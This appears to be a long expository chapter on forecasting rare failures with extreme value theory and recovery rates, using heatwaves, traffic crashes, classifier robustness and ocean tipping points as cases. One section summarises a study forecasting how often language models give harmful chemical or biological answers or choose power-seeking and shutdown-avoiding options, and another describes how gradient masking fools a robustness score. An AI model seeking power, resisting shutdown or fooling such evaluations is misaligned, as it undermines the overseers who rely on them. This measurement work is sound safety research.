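Several estimators work well only when failures make up more than half of the largest values. *Robust Tail Index Estimation under Random Censoring via Minimum Density Power Divergence* (Guesmia, Necir and Meraghni, 2025) presents one that a few outliers cannot easily distort, but it still requires this proportion, p, to be above 1/2. According to the paper, the tail may contain too little information below that level for the usual normal approximation to hold.

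The variance of a related estimator shows how abruptly this happens. It is proportional to p/(2p − 1), where p is the share of the largest values that are failures. This factor is 1.1 when p is 90%, 3 at 60%, 25.5 at 51% and infinite at 50%.

Necir and colleagues remove this barrier. Their estimator raises the estimated survival probabilities to a power, so that they shrink faster in the far tail, and leaves out a few of the largest observations because data there are too sparse for a stable estimate. They prove that its errors are approximately normal in large samples for any fixed p above zero. The simpler ratio from 2008 already had such a theory, and their work extends it to a different family of estimators.

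These methods could help an operator even if only one in ten of the most severe tests ended in failure, but not if no test ever did.

### Tests with a ceiling

A test programme can produce many failures and still give no information about the upper tail of tolerance. Suppose an operator runs 100 tests, raising the severity in each until the model fails, but the equipment cannot go beyond severity 5. The model fails in 30 tests and reaches severity 5 without failing in the other 70. The operator can estimate R(5) as 0.7 and trace the recovery curve up to that point. But the 70 largest values of T are censored at 5, so the operator cannot tell whether the curve falls steeply at 5.1 or declines slowly to 50.

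Einmahl and colleagues call this the "completely censored situation" and state that estimation is impossible. It arises when tolerance has a heavy tail with no upper limit but the severity of the tests is limited. In the opposite case, where tolerance has a limit but the tests do not, almost every large value of T ends in an observed failure, and censoring hardly matters. The operator's log differs in having no failures at any severity, so the curve cannot be estimated from it even below 5.

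Ceilings are easy to overlook because the share of failures may look stable over the range the tests cover. Necir and colleagues warn that such stability does not justify using their theory when something fixes a maximum in advance, such as the end date of a study. In a fixed set of test prompts or simulated shifts, the most severe case the designers included is a maximum of this kind.

### The tail that matters for safety

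Failures happen when tolerance is unusually low, so the operator needs to estimate the lower tail of T. To claim that R(7) is at least 0.99, the operator has to show that T is 7 or less on no more than one occasion in a hundred. Even a good estimate of the upper tail would not show this, because it describes the occasions when the model is unusually tolerant.

Right-censoring usually does little harm to estimates of the lower tail, because in an ordinary life test the weakest units fail first and only the long lifetimes remain hidden. The operator has no such early failures. If the model is as robust as the operator hopes, even its lowest tolerances lie above 5, beyond the largest shift it has survived, so every shift in the log falls below the lower tail.

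Extreme value theory can describe a lower tail if the analyst reverses the sign and studies the largest values of −T. If tolerance can come arbitrarily close to zero but not fall below it, the theory implies that for small s

1 − R(s) ≈ c × s^β,

where c is a constant and β is −1/γ. The Weibull curve has this same form at low severities, so the theory gives some support for using it. However, it does not supply β. Different choices of β moved the operator's lower bound on R(7) from 0.78 to 0.0005, and extreme value theory cannot choose between them without failures.

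An operator who can test copies of the model can stop before all of them fail. The operator could test 200 copies, each on a different example of the shift, and raise the severity for all of them together until 20 had failed. This would give the 20 lowest tolerances exactly. The other 180 would be censored, meaning they are known only to lie above the final severity, but this does not harm an estimate of the lower tail. The 20 values could support an estimate of the severity at which one model in a hundred fails. An estimate for one in 10,000 would again depend on extrapolation.

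### How much data does extrapolation save?

The operator can still forecast severity without failures, but it is unclear how much better the extreme value formulas are than simple counting. In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities Under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (Winter Simulation Conference, 2025), Ahn, Juneja and colleagues calculated how many observations each method needs to estimate a small probability to within 10%, with 95% confidence.

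An analyst can estimate the probability of exceeding a limit by counting the cases beyond it and dividing by the number of observations. Estimating a probability P this way takes roughly 480/P observations, which is 4.8 million for one in 10,000 and 480 million for one in a million. The number grows far more slowly as P shrinks if the analyst knows that the data follow a normal, exponential or simple Pareto distribution and only has to estimate its parameters.

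The generalized Pareto distribution did much worse. Even when the simulated data followed it exactly, the method needed more observations than counting unless the probability was below about one in a million. In a harder test, the data had a heavy tail that only approached the generalized Pareto form. At a probability of about one in a million, the estimate was not within 10% at any threshold tried, even with more than a billion observations. Ahn and colleagues conclude that counting may be more reliable for probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100, where researchers commonly use extreme value theory.

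The finding applies to heavy tails and to particular estimators of γ and σ, and other estimators might do better. An accuracy of 10% is also a strict standard, since an operator might only need to know whether severity 7 occurs once in 1,000 exposures or once in 100,000. Most importantly, counting is an alternative only with a great many observations. The operator has 300, none at severity 7, so counting gives an estimate of zero and an upper bound of 1%. Extreme value theory gives a smaller and more specific number, but the simulations suggest it could be far from the truth.

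Choosing the wrong family of distributions can matter even more. Ahn and colleagues describe a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. If a normal distribution is fitted to it, the chance of exceeding 16.3 is about 4 in a million, but with a generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data, the chance is about 1,000 times higher.

### A heatwave above the fitted limit

In late June 2021, a heatwave in the Pacific Northwest broke temperature records by several degrees. In *Rapid attribution analysis of the extraordinary heat wave on the Pacific coast*, Philip, Kew and colleagues (2022) studied the temperature on the hottest day of each year, averaged over a region that includes Portland, Seattle and Vancouver. They fitted a generalized extreme value distribution to the years up to 2020 and let its location parameter rise with global mean temperature.

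The distribution described those years very well. Its γ was about −0.4, which implied an upper limit of 35.5 °C, give or take 1.3 degrees. The previous record was 34.0 °C. In 2021 the temperature reached 39.7 °C, more than four degrees above the limit.

Philip and colleagues then tried two other ways of fitting the distribution.

| Treatment of 2021 | γ | How rare the heatwave was |
|---|---|---|
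| Left out | About −0.4 | Impossible |
| Left out, but rejecting any fit with a limit below 39.7 °C | About −0.2 | Once in 10,000 years or rarer |
| Included | About −0.2 (95% interval −0.5 to 0) | About once in 1,000 years, and at least 100 years apart |

They found none of the three fully satisfactory and used the last for their estimate. They could not tell whether the heatwave was very bad luck or whether climate feedbacks had amplified it, so that it came from a different population than earlier heatwaves. If feedbacks had amplified it, the tail had changed form, and no fit to the earlier years could have been expected to work.

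Other researchers blamed the way analysts had used the data. In *Explaining the unexplainable*, Zhang, Risser and colleagues (2023) fitted several models to temperatures from 438 weather stations, using only data up to 2020. When they fitted each station separately and included only greenhouse gases as an influence on the trend, the 2021 temperature exceeded the fitted limit at more than 38% of stations. Adding drought, El Niño and urban growth reduced this to 28%. Also using data from nearby stations in each fit reduced it to 10.3%, and accounting for heatwaves that strike many stations at once reduced it to 3.4%.

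Berkeley Lab's summary of this work, *Leveraging extremal dependence to better characterize the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave*, rejects the view that the heatwave "broke" statistical methods. The improvement is impressive, and pooling related records is good practice. But the researchers designed the model after the event, and some of its limits are so high that a temperature below them is only weak evidence for the model. The changes in the results also show that the first limit depended on the model as well as the weather.

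Even the sign of γ is in dispute. *When record breaking heat waves should not surprise* applies the threshold approach to Portland and estimates a heavy tail, which has no upper limit, and a return period of 300 to 1,000 years. *The 2021 heatwave was less rare in Western Canada than previously thought* (Malinina and Gillett, 2024) also disputes how exceptional the event was.

Researchers studied this heatwave because it was extreme, so it cannot show on its own how often fitted limits fail. Thompson, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *The most at-risk regions in the world for high-impact heatwaves*, left out the hottest year in each of 136 regions and fitted a distribution to the rest. In 41 regions, the omitted year was hotter than the distribution could plausibly produce. This overstates the problem somewhat, because leaving out the largest value makes the fitted tail too short. The same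 thing happened in 26% and 24% of cases in simulations from two climate models, and combining 50 runs for each region only reduced this to 18% and 22%, so short records were not the whole explanation.

One response is to stop using distributions with a fixed upper limit. *Extending the blended generalized extreme value distribution* (2024) calls such a limit unrealistic in many applications, because the fitted model may have given a new record zero probability. The paper uses a tail with no upper limit instead and reports better forecasts of extreme heat and sea level. *Statistics of Temperature Extremes and Implications for Electrical Power Infrastructure* (2026), a study of the French power system, still interprets the limit physically, as the maximum possible temperature, but also estimates the limit's uncertainty.

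That uncertainty is large when γ is close to zero, because the limit is u − σ/γ. For the operator's log, with a threshold of 4 and a scale of 0.5, a γ of −0.2 puts the limit at 6.5, which would make a shift of severity 7 impossible, while a γ of −0.1 puts it at 9. With only 20 values above the threshold, the standard error of γ is about 0.2, so the operator has no good reason to rule out a shift of severity 7.

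## How accurate have extreme value forecasts been when checked?

The 2021 heatwave tested forecasts of severity. Researchers have also used extreme value theory to forecast failures, and some have compared their forecasts with what happened. Most of these comparisons are from road traffic, where the failures are crashes. Others concern harmful answers from language models and small changes to images that fool a classifier. The results matter to the operator because the same method could use 300 logged drops in performance to estimate the chance that the next drop will exceed 1.

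### Predicting crashes from near-collisions

Traffic engineers often measure how close two vehicles came to a crash by their time to collision, the number of seconds before they would touch if neither changed speed. This time reaches zero in a crash. A car 10 metres behind another and travelling 5 metres per second faster has a time to collision of 2 seconds.

Extreme value formulas describe unusually large values, so engineers reverse the sign. A near-collision with 0.5 seconds to spare becomes −0.5, and the boundary of failure is 0. They fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a threshold u, such as −1.5, and calculate the chance that one of these near-collisions ends in a crash:

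P(crash) = [1 − γu/σ]^(−1/γ).

If u is −1.5, σ is 0.4 and γ is −0.2, the chance of a crash is about 1 in 1,000. With the same u and σ, it falls to about 1 in 65,000 if γ is −0.25, and to zero if γ is −0.3, because the fitted values then stop short of 0.

Near-collisions are far more common than crashes, so a few weeks of recordings might replace years of crash records. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, tested this at 12 junctions with traffic lights by forecasting right-angle collisions from eight hours of observation. Seven of the 12 forecasts fell within the confidence interval calculated from the junction's crash history. One forecast, 387 collisions, was so high that Tarko left it off a chart whose axis ends at 50. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud reproduce the chart in their talk slides, *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*.

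Eight hours of observation was too short. Songchitruksa and Tarko found by simulation that three to six weeks would give about the same precision as four years of crash counts. *Freeway safety estimation using extreme value theory approaches* (2014) had a similar problem with 4,189 lane changes, recorded for about three hours at each of 29 stretches of freeway. Its crash estimates varied so much that the paper recommends ranking roads by the severity of their near-collisions instead.

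A cleaner test is to leave known crashes out of the data and predict them from the remaining near-collisions. Cavadas, Azevedo and colleagues (2018) did this in *Road safety of passing maneuvers*, using data from 100 volunteers who overtook other vehicles on a simulated two-lane road.

| Type of collision | Near-collisions used | Crashes left out | Predicted chance of a crash | Observed chance (95% interval) |
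|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on | 463 | 9 | 1.95% | 1.91% (0.67% to 3.14%) |
| Rear-end | 492 | 2 | 0.33% | 0.40% (0% to 0.96%) |

Eleven crashes are too few to confirm that the predictions are as accurate as they look, since a forecast of 1% or 3% for head-on collisions would also have fallen within the interval. The test was not blind, because Cavadas and colleagues tried several cut-offs and ways of preparing the data, and chose among them partly by how accurate the predictions were. The conditions also favoured the method, because the crashes and the near-collisions involved the same drivers on the same simulated roads.

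In *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory*, Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson (2017) used a 250,000 km field test on real roads to estimate how often rear-end collisions would occur. They judged the result "reasonable" compared with an estimate based on crash statistics.

### Five junctions in Leeds

*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) forecasts crashes from near-collisions in simulated traffic, because a planner comparing designs for an unbuilt junction has no recordings to use. The researchers chose five existing junctions in Leeds so that they could check the forecasts against police records for 2021 to 2023. A driving model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries controlled the simulated cars, and they simulated each junction's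 morning peak hour five times.

When Liu and colleagues fitted each of the five runs separately and averaged the forecasts, the results for all five junctions fell within the 95% interval around the junction's recorded crash rate. When they pooled the runs and fitted them together, the forecasts for only three junctions did.

One of the two misses came from the same mistake as the heatwave forecasts. The pooled fit for that junction had a threshold of −1.5, a σ of 0.42 and a γ of −0.33, which puts the upper limit at about −0.23. Under this fit, no two cars could come closer than 0.23 seconds to a collision, so the forecast was zero crashes, but police had recorded two in three years. At the other junction, the limit was barely above 0, and the forecast was 0.01 crashes a year when the actual rate was one a year.

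Averaging separate fits avoids a forecast of zero as long as one of the five fits allows a crash. This may explain why averaging had a better hit rate, so the hit rate does not show that the individual fits were more accurate. The pooled forecasts had a slightly smaller average error, 0.56 crashes a year compared with 0.61.

Getting five out of five is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because police recorded only 17 crashes at the five junctions, which makes the intervals very wide. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would have fallen within all five. Unlike such a guess, the forecasts correctly identified the junction with the most crashes. But Liu and colleagues scaled up from the morning peak to all 8,760 hours of the year, as if traffic were always that heavy, so some of the agreement may come from errors that cancel out.

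The forecasts depended heavily on the quality of the simulated driving. Liu and colleagues repeated the work with a standard simulator in which cars follow fixed rules, without tuning it to the junctions. The near-collisions fell into irregular clusters, and every forecast was either zero or invalid.

The trained driving model also produced some crashes, but counting them gave terrible forecasts. It produced none at three junctions and the equivalent of 1,752 and 47,304 a year at the other two. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training data contained many near-collisions but hardly any crashes, so the model learned to imitate only near-collisions. An operator who simulates shifts could have the same problem, with drops in performance that are realistic up to a point but failures that are too unrealistic to use.

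### Near-collisions of the wrong kind

The clearest failure of the method comes from the 100-car study, which recorded about a year of ordinary driving in cars fitted with cameras and radar. Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud examined cases where the instrumented car hit, or nearly hit, the vehicle in front. There were 384 near-crashes, 29 of them with radar signals good enough to calculate a time to collision. From those 29, they estimated the expected number of crashes in the study, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.09. There had been 14 crashes.

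The forecast was too low by a factor of about 175. Its narrow interval did not reflect the size of this error because it covered only the uncertainty in the fitted numbers and relied on the assumption that crashes were more extreme versions of the near-crashes. Most crashes were a different kind of event. All but two happened in stop-start traffic, whereas the 29 near-crashes happened at higher speeds.

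The definitions probably contributed. A near-crash required a rapid evasive manoeuvre, such as braking at more than half the acceleration of gravity, while a crash was any contact at any speed. So a driver who rolled gently into the next car in a queue had crashed, but one who stopped just short might not have had a near-crash. As with the shuttle seals, the measurements hardly covered one of the ways failure could happen.

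Jonasson and Rootzen (2014), in *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies*, report a "severe discrepancy" between near-crashes and crashes. They argue that the crashes were the less useful data, because rear-end crashes of the kind in this study have little relevance for road safety. On this view, the near-crashes might still predict serious collisions at speed. The study had only two crashes outside stop-start traffic, which is too few to test this well but far more than forecast.

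The same talk includes a more favourable case. Researchers recorded 117 drives along a 2.3-mile stretch of an American highway and measured how close each car came to leaving the road. They forecast 12 departures a year, and the road had an average of 1.8 departure crashes a year. Jonasson and colleagues count this as tentative support. The forecast is almost seven times the crash figure, but the two count different events, since a car can leave the road without crashing.

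*Safety analysis of passing maneuvers using extreme value theory* (Farah and Azevedo, 2017) repeats Jonasson and Rootzen's advice to analyse different types of situation separately. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, 2026), a review of 56 sources, concludes that no measure of closeness is valid everywhere. For example, the usual time-to-collision measure suits cars that follow one another but not cars whose paths cross.

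*Re-evaluating the Use of Near-Crashes as Surrogates for Crashes* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Researchers rated the severity of 2,000 near-crashes from a larger successor to the 100-car study and compared them with real crashes. They concluded that near-crashes are a practical substitute in studies of moderate and severe events, but left extreme crashes to future research. Researchers have the fewest records of extreme crashes and most need a substitute for them.

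Some recent studies do not test the step from near-collision to crash. Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, report good predictive accuracy for "crash occurrence risk" at 28 sites along a road in Miami, but they define this risk as the chance that the time to collision falls below a set threshold. A model could predict these near-collisions well and still be wrong about how many end in a crash.

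### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

A developer may test a language model on a thousand queries before release, and users may then send it billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used extreme value theory to predict what behaviors would appear over the larger number of queries.

A language model's answers to the same query vary, so a query that it almost always refuses may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues measure closeness to failure by the elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a query produces a given behaviour. One harmless answer is weak evidence about p, but testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. For one specific text, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each piece of that text, which takes much less computation.

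They then convert p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

The score is −1.93 when p is 0.1%, −1.53 when p is 1%, and 0.37 when p is 50%. It rises without limit as p approaches 100%, so extending a straight line through the scores never gives a probability above 100%.

The forecast assumes that the scores have a light tail, with γ equal to 0. In that case, the score that one query in n exceeds is

ψ(n) = A + B ln n.

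This is the earlier formula for extreme quantiles with γ = 0 and B in place of σ. To find A and B, Jones and colleagues take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. They fit a straight line through the ten points and extend it to larger values of n. Fixing γ at 0 avoids the unstable estimates of γ that caused problems in the traffic studies, but the forecasts will be wrong if the tail has another shape.

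Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p above 0.1% and one in 1,000 has a p above 1%. Between these two points, −ln p shrinks by a third, and the line implies that each further tenfold increase in queries will shrink it by a third of its remaining value.

| Number of queries | −ln p | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.9 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.0 | 13% |

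The main experiment concerned requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance. They divided these into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and separate large sets of 10,000 to 90,000, representing use after release. They used each small set to forecast the highest p in the large one, which they call the worst-query risk. They also forecast it with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and so extrapolates from typical queries instead of the most dangerous ones.

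The forecasts from the ten highest scores were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. Underestimates are more harmful than overestimates because they make a developer think a model is safer than it is.

The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. The method was within one power of ten for 72% of forecasts. If that figure and the average error cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Many of the probabilities were tiny, so even errors this large could be small in absolute terms, and the average absolute error was below 0.02. Forecasts were more accurate with larger test sets. With 900 test queries and 90,000 in use, 86% were within a factor of ten.

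Another experiment is closer to the operator's situation because it used only test sets without a failure. Jones and colleagues counted a query as a failure if its p exceeded a chosen level between 10% and 90%, and they forecast the fraction of all queries that would fail. Their average error was about 0.8 powers of ten, or a factor of six, while the baseline was wrong by 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten. Seeing no failures in 1,000 queries would by itself have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 0.3%.

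Risk can also build up over many queries, even when each is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. If 100,000 queries each have a 0.003% chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 95%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test queries with an average error of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Most of these results concern the probability of one specific text, which is easy to calculate but misses other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a telling keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest p would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

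They also tried the method on choices a model might make without a hostile user. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions, each giving the model a job and a personality, and asked it multiple-choice questions on topics like gaining power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the baseline. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test set have pushed that probability above 50%, but in those cases the error rose to 0.14, against 0.18 for the baseline, so the method's advantage was also smaller.

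In all these experiments, Jones and colleagues extrapolated to a larger number of queries from the same distribution as the test queries. They say they did not study distribution shift, and they note that real attackers may adapt their queries to the model and that users may put it to new uses. The largest increase they tested was about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 queries to a billion would be a millionfold increase. They expect the line to extend that far, but checking this would take too many queries.

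The operator could borrow the idea by replaying each of the 300 shifts many times on copies of the model and recording how often they fail to recover. A shift from which the real model recovered might cause failure one time in 50. The operator could then use the highest of these failure rates to forecast the worst of the next 30,000 shifts, provided that they come from the same mix. That mix has never included severity 7, so the rates could not be used to forecast what happens there.

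### CLEVER and the hidden gradients

Machine learning researchers had earlier used extreme value theory to try to estimate something much closer to tolerance. An image classifier may change its answer after an alteration too small for a person to see. For a given image, the size of the smallest alteration that changes the answer is the classifier's tolerance in the most damaging direction. Searching for such alterations gives only an upper limit on this size, since a better search might find a smaller one, but a guarantee of safety requires a lower limit.

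Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER to estimate that lower limit. A classifier gives every possible label a number and answers with the highest. Let g be the lead of the winning label over a rival. The answer changes when g falls to 0, so this is the boundary of failure. If g can't fall by more than L for each unit of change to the image, then

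smallest harmful change ≥ g / L.

With a lead of 6 and an L of 3, no change smaller than 2 can make the rival win.

The classifier's output gives g directly, but L is hard to find because it is the steepest gradient anywhere in the region around the image. Images in one of the datasets have 150,528 input values, far too many for an exhaustive search. Weng and colleagues measured the gradient at 1,024 random points near the image and kept the largest. They did this 500 times and fitted an extreme value distribution with an upper limit to the 500 maxima. They divided g by the fitted limit, their estimate of L, to get the score, and capped the score at the radius of the region they had sampled.

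CLEVER estimates tolerance without observing a single failure, which is impossible from a log of recoveries. It can do this because it uses the model's internals and the formula connecting gradient to tolerance is a theorem. Its weak point is the estimate of L, the steepest gradient. If L is really 12 and the fitted limit is 3, the score will be 2, although a change of 0.5 might be enough to fool the classifier.

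Weng and colleagues checked the scores against two established attacks. A score is too high if an attack succeeds with a smaller change. This happened for at most 4% of images on two large image classifiers. On a third, Inception-v3, it happened for 15% to 25% of images, depending on the target label, when they used the stronger attack and one of two measures of a change's size. They found that the scores in these cases were too high by a fairly small amount. The other scores could still be too high, because both attacks may have missed a smaller harmful change.

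Goodfellow (2018) argued in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that the score could be badly wrong without anyone noticing. He took an ordinary, fragile classifier and rounded each input value to the nearest of many levels before passing it in. With 255 rounding steps, this hardly changes how the classifier behaves, but it makes the output flat almost everywhere, with sudden jumps. Random points nearly always land on the flat parts, where the gradient is zero, so CLEVER rates the classifier as extremely robust.

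Because the theorem does not cover sudden jumps, Goodfellow replaced each one with a steep but continuous ramp, which the theorem does cover. Narrowing the ramps can make the chance that any sampled point lands on one as small as one likes. The steepest gradients still exist, but if no sampled point lands on a ramp, an extreme value distribution fitted to the sample cannot reveal them, just as a log of ordinary shifts cannot reveal a rare corrupted data feed.

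Goodfellow adds that this can happen by accident, since computers round very small gradients to zero. CLEVER cannot detect the problem, so a user who gets a good score cannot tell whether the model is robust or its gradients are hidden. Goodfellow also notes that CLEVER only estimates a bound, so its score is not itself a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who invented CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that the score is a tool for designers, who know how their network processes an image, so the software can skip a known rounding step when calculating gradients and treat the rounded image as the input. They tested this on 100 images with a large classifier, adding either rounding or image compression. For randomly chosen target labels, the average score was 0.36 without these steps, 0.26 with rounding and 0.28 with compression. Neither step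 made the classifier look more robust.

They also argued that accidental rounding should rarely matter, because CLEVER uses the network's raw output, before the stage where gradients tend to vanish, and samples many points around each image. This is a good answer for hidden gradients that the designer knows about, but Goodfellow had already accepted that users could get reasonable estimates by finding and removing the cause. His more serious objection concerned causes that nobody has noticed, and the reply gives no general test for those.

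The operator's log could have a similar problem. If the monitoring software reported every drop below 0.3 as zero, most shifts would appear to have no effect, and the model would look much further from failure than it was.

### Why a good fit was not enough

The forecasts depended on different assumptions, and the checks did not test all of them equally well.

| Forecast | Assumption that held | Assumption that failed or remains untested |
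|---|---|---|
| Crashes in the driving simulator | Near-collisions and crashes arose under the same conditions | That the agreement would survive a test with more than 11 crashes |
| Rear-end crashes in the 100-car study | None that the check could confirm | That crashes were more extreme versions of the near-crashes |
| Crashes at the Leeds junctions | Simulated near-collisions were realistic enough to pick out the worst junction | That the fitted tail reached as far as a crash |
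| Rare language model behaviour | The highest scores often followed a straight line | That later queries resemble the test queries |
| CLEVER | Gradients near an image have an upper limit | That random points reveal how high it is |

Checking how well the distribution fitted the data did not reveal which forecasts would fail. Weng and colleagues ran a standard test of fit on their sampled gradients, and nearly all the images passed. The first heatwave forecast also fitted its data well. Such tests compare the distribution with values already in the sample, but the errors came from what the sample lacked, such as low-speed near-crashes or the steep parts of a staircase.

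The forecasts were most accurate when the failures arose in the same way as the near misses and under the same conditions, as in the driving simulator and language model experiments. The operator can check for this by comparing the causes of deep and shallow drops. If gradual changes in the incoming data cause the shallow drops and missing data causes the deep ones, the operator should fit the two groups separately, even if that leaves very few deep drops.

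A shift of severity 7 would change the conditions. None of these checks used near misses at one level of stress to predict failures at a higher level, so even the successful ones give the operator little reason to trust a forecast of R(7).

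## Does slower recovery show how close failure is?

A log can record how long each recovery took as well as how deep the drop was. Some systems recover from small disturbances more slowly as they get closer to an abrupt failure. If the recovery rate falls in a known way, an operator can extend the trend to zero to estimate the failure threshold without having seen a failure.

The threshold is one kind of tolerance, the severity at which the model's normal state would disappear if severity rose slowly and stayed high. The model might survive a brief shift above the threshold or fail after a sudden shift below it.

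### Why recovery slows near a tipping point

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change in conditions moves a system abruptly to a different state. One of the simplest equations that has one is

dx/dt = μ − x².

Here x is the state of the system, such as a model's performance, and μ measures how favourable conditions are. (This μ is not the location parameter in the extreme value formulas.) While μ is positive, x can stay constant at two values, √μ and −√μ. The state at √μ is stable. If x is slightly higher, x² exceeds μ and x falls back, and if x is slightly lower, it rises again. The state at −√μ is unstable, and if x drops below it, x keeps falling, which represents failure in this equation.

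As conditions worsen, μ shrinks and the two states move closer together. They meet at μ = 0, and when μ is negative, x falls no matter where it starts. Mathematicians call this a fold or saddle-node bifurcation.

To find the recovery rate, let y be a small displacement from the stable state, so that x = √μ + y. The equation becomes

dy/dt = −2√μ × y − y².

When y is small, the y² term is negligible, and the displacement shrinks in proportion to e^(−λt), where

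λ = 2√μ.

When μ is 1, the recovery rate λ is 2, so a disturbance shrinks to 37% of its size in half a unit of time. When μ is 0.01, λ is 0.2, and the same recovery takes five units. Researchers call this slowdown near the threshold "critical slowing down". Because λ² = 4μ, if μ falls steadily, λ² falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the threshold.

An analyst can also estimate λ without deliberately disturbing the system, by measuring how it fluctuates under small random disturbances. When recovery is slow, the effect of each disturbance lasts longer, so successive measurements become more alike and the state drifts further from normal. The correlation between measurements taken a time Δ apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−λΔ). The variance of the fluctuations is proportional to 1/λ, so a fall in λ from 2.0 to 1.6 raises the variance by 25%. Stronger disturbances would also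 raise the variance, even if recovery had not slowed.

### Extrapolating to a threshold

For example, an operator might hold a copy of a model at a fixed severity of shift, add a small extra disturbance and time the recovery. Suppose the recovery rate λ is 2.0 per hour at severity 0 and 1.6 at severity 1, so λ² falls from 4.00 to 2.56. If it kept falling by 1.44 per unit of severity, it would reach zero at severity 4.00/1.44, or about 2.8.

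This estimate assumes that the tipping point is a fold. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (*From trends to optimized forecasts*, 2026) point out that a Hopf bifurcation, where a system starts to oscillate, is just as likely to be relevant. Near a Hopf bifurcation, λ itself falls linearly, so the same two measurements put the threshold at severity 2.0/0.4 = 5.

| λ at severity 0 | λ at severity 1 | Threshold if λ² falls in a straight line | Threshold if λ does |
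|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 5.0 |
| 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

Measuring a rate of 1.7 instead of 1.6 moves the fold estimate from 2.8 to 3.6. Choosing the wrong kind of tipping point matters even more, and two measurements are not enough to detect the mistake, since a straight line fits any two points. A third measurement at severity 2 would help, but it would have to be precise, because the predicted rate there is 1.06 for a fold and 1.2 for a Hopf bifurcation.

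The operator with 300 recoveries could try this too. If λ were 2.0 at severity 3 and 1.6 at severity 5, the estimated threshold would be 8.6 for a fold and 13 for a Hopf bifurcation, both above the severity of 7 that the operator expects. If λ were 1.4 at severity 5 instead, the fold estimate would be 6.9, just below the expected severity.

### Cyanobacteria and yeast

In *Recovery rates reflect distance to a tipping point in a living system* (2012), Veraart, Faassen and colleagues looked for critical slowing down in cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic microbes. Too much light inhibits their growth. A dense population shades itself, but a thinner one lets in more light, which thins it further, so the population collapses once the light passes a critical level. The researchers exposed a laboratory population to increasing light, disturbed it slightly along the way and measured how quickly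 it recovered.

The population recovered more slowly as it came closer to the critical level, over a large range of conditions, and the autocorrelation of its natural fluctuations also rose. But Veraart and colleagues concluded that random variation makes it impossible to predict when a collapse will happen. They suggested using recovery rates to rank systems from resilient to fragile. This requires only that λ falls as a system nears a threshold, so the exact curve need not be known.

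Dai and colleagues (2012) found a similar pattern in yeast. They mapped the conditions under which laboratory populations survive or collapse, and found that near the tipping point, fluctuations grew larger and lasted longer, and the populations became more vulnerable to disturbance.

The systems in both experiments had tipping points. An operator can't assume that a model has one, because its performance may decline gradually as severity rises. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites a large analysis of field data in which researchers could rarely detect threshold responses. A straight line fitted to falling recovery rates will give a threshold even if none exists.

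### Dating a collapse of the Atlantic circulation

The best-known attempt to use slowing recovery to predict the date of a collapse concerns the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm surface water north and cold deep water south. It helps keep Western Europe mild. Some ocean models have a tipping point at which extra fresh water in the North Atlantic, for example from melting ice, shuts the circulation down.

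Continuous measurements of the circulation began only in 2004, so Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, used sea surface temperatures from part of the North Atlantic from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They subtracted twice the global average warming to isolate the effect of the currents. They then fitted a version of the fold equation with random disturbances, assuming that μ was constant until some unknown date and has fallen linearly since.

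The published article puts the collapse around the middle of this century, with a 95% interval of 2037 to 2109. The preprint by Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen gave 2057 as the most likely year and an interval of 2034 to 2128. Both intervals depend on the assumption that the fold equation and the straight-line decline are correct. In the preprint, variance and autocorrelation, calculated over 50-year windows, both rose above their earlier range around 1970.

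Even under those assumptions, the conditions for early warning are "marginally fulfilled" by about 150 years of records, according to the preprint. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's formula for the error in the autocorrelation implies a standard error for λ of about √(2λ/T), where T is the length of the record. In the worked example, an operator relying on ordinary fluctuations would need about 1,200 hours (seven weeks) at constant severity to measure a rate of 1.6 per hour to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

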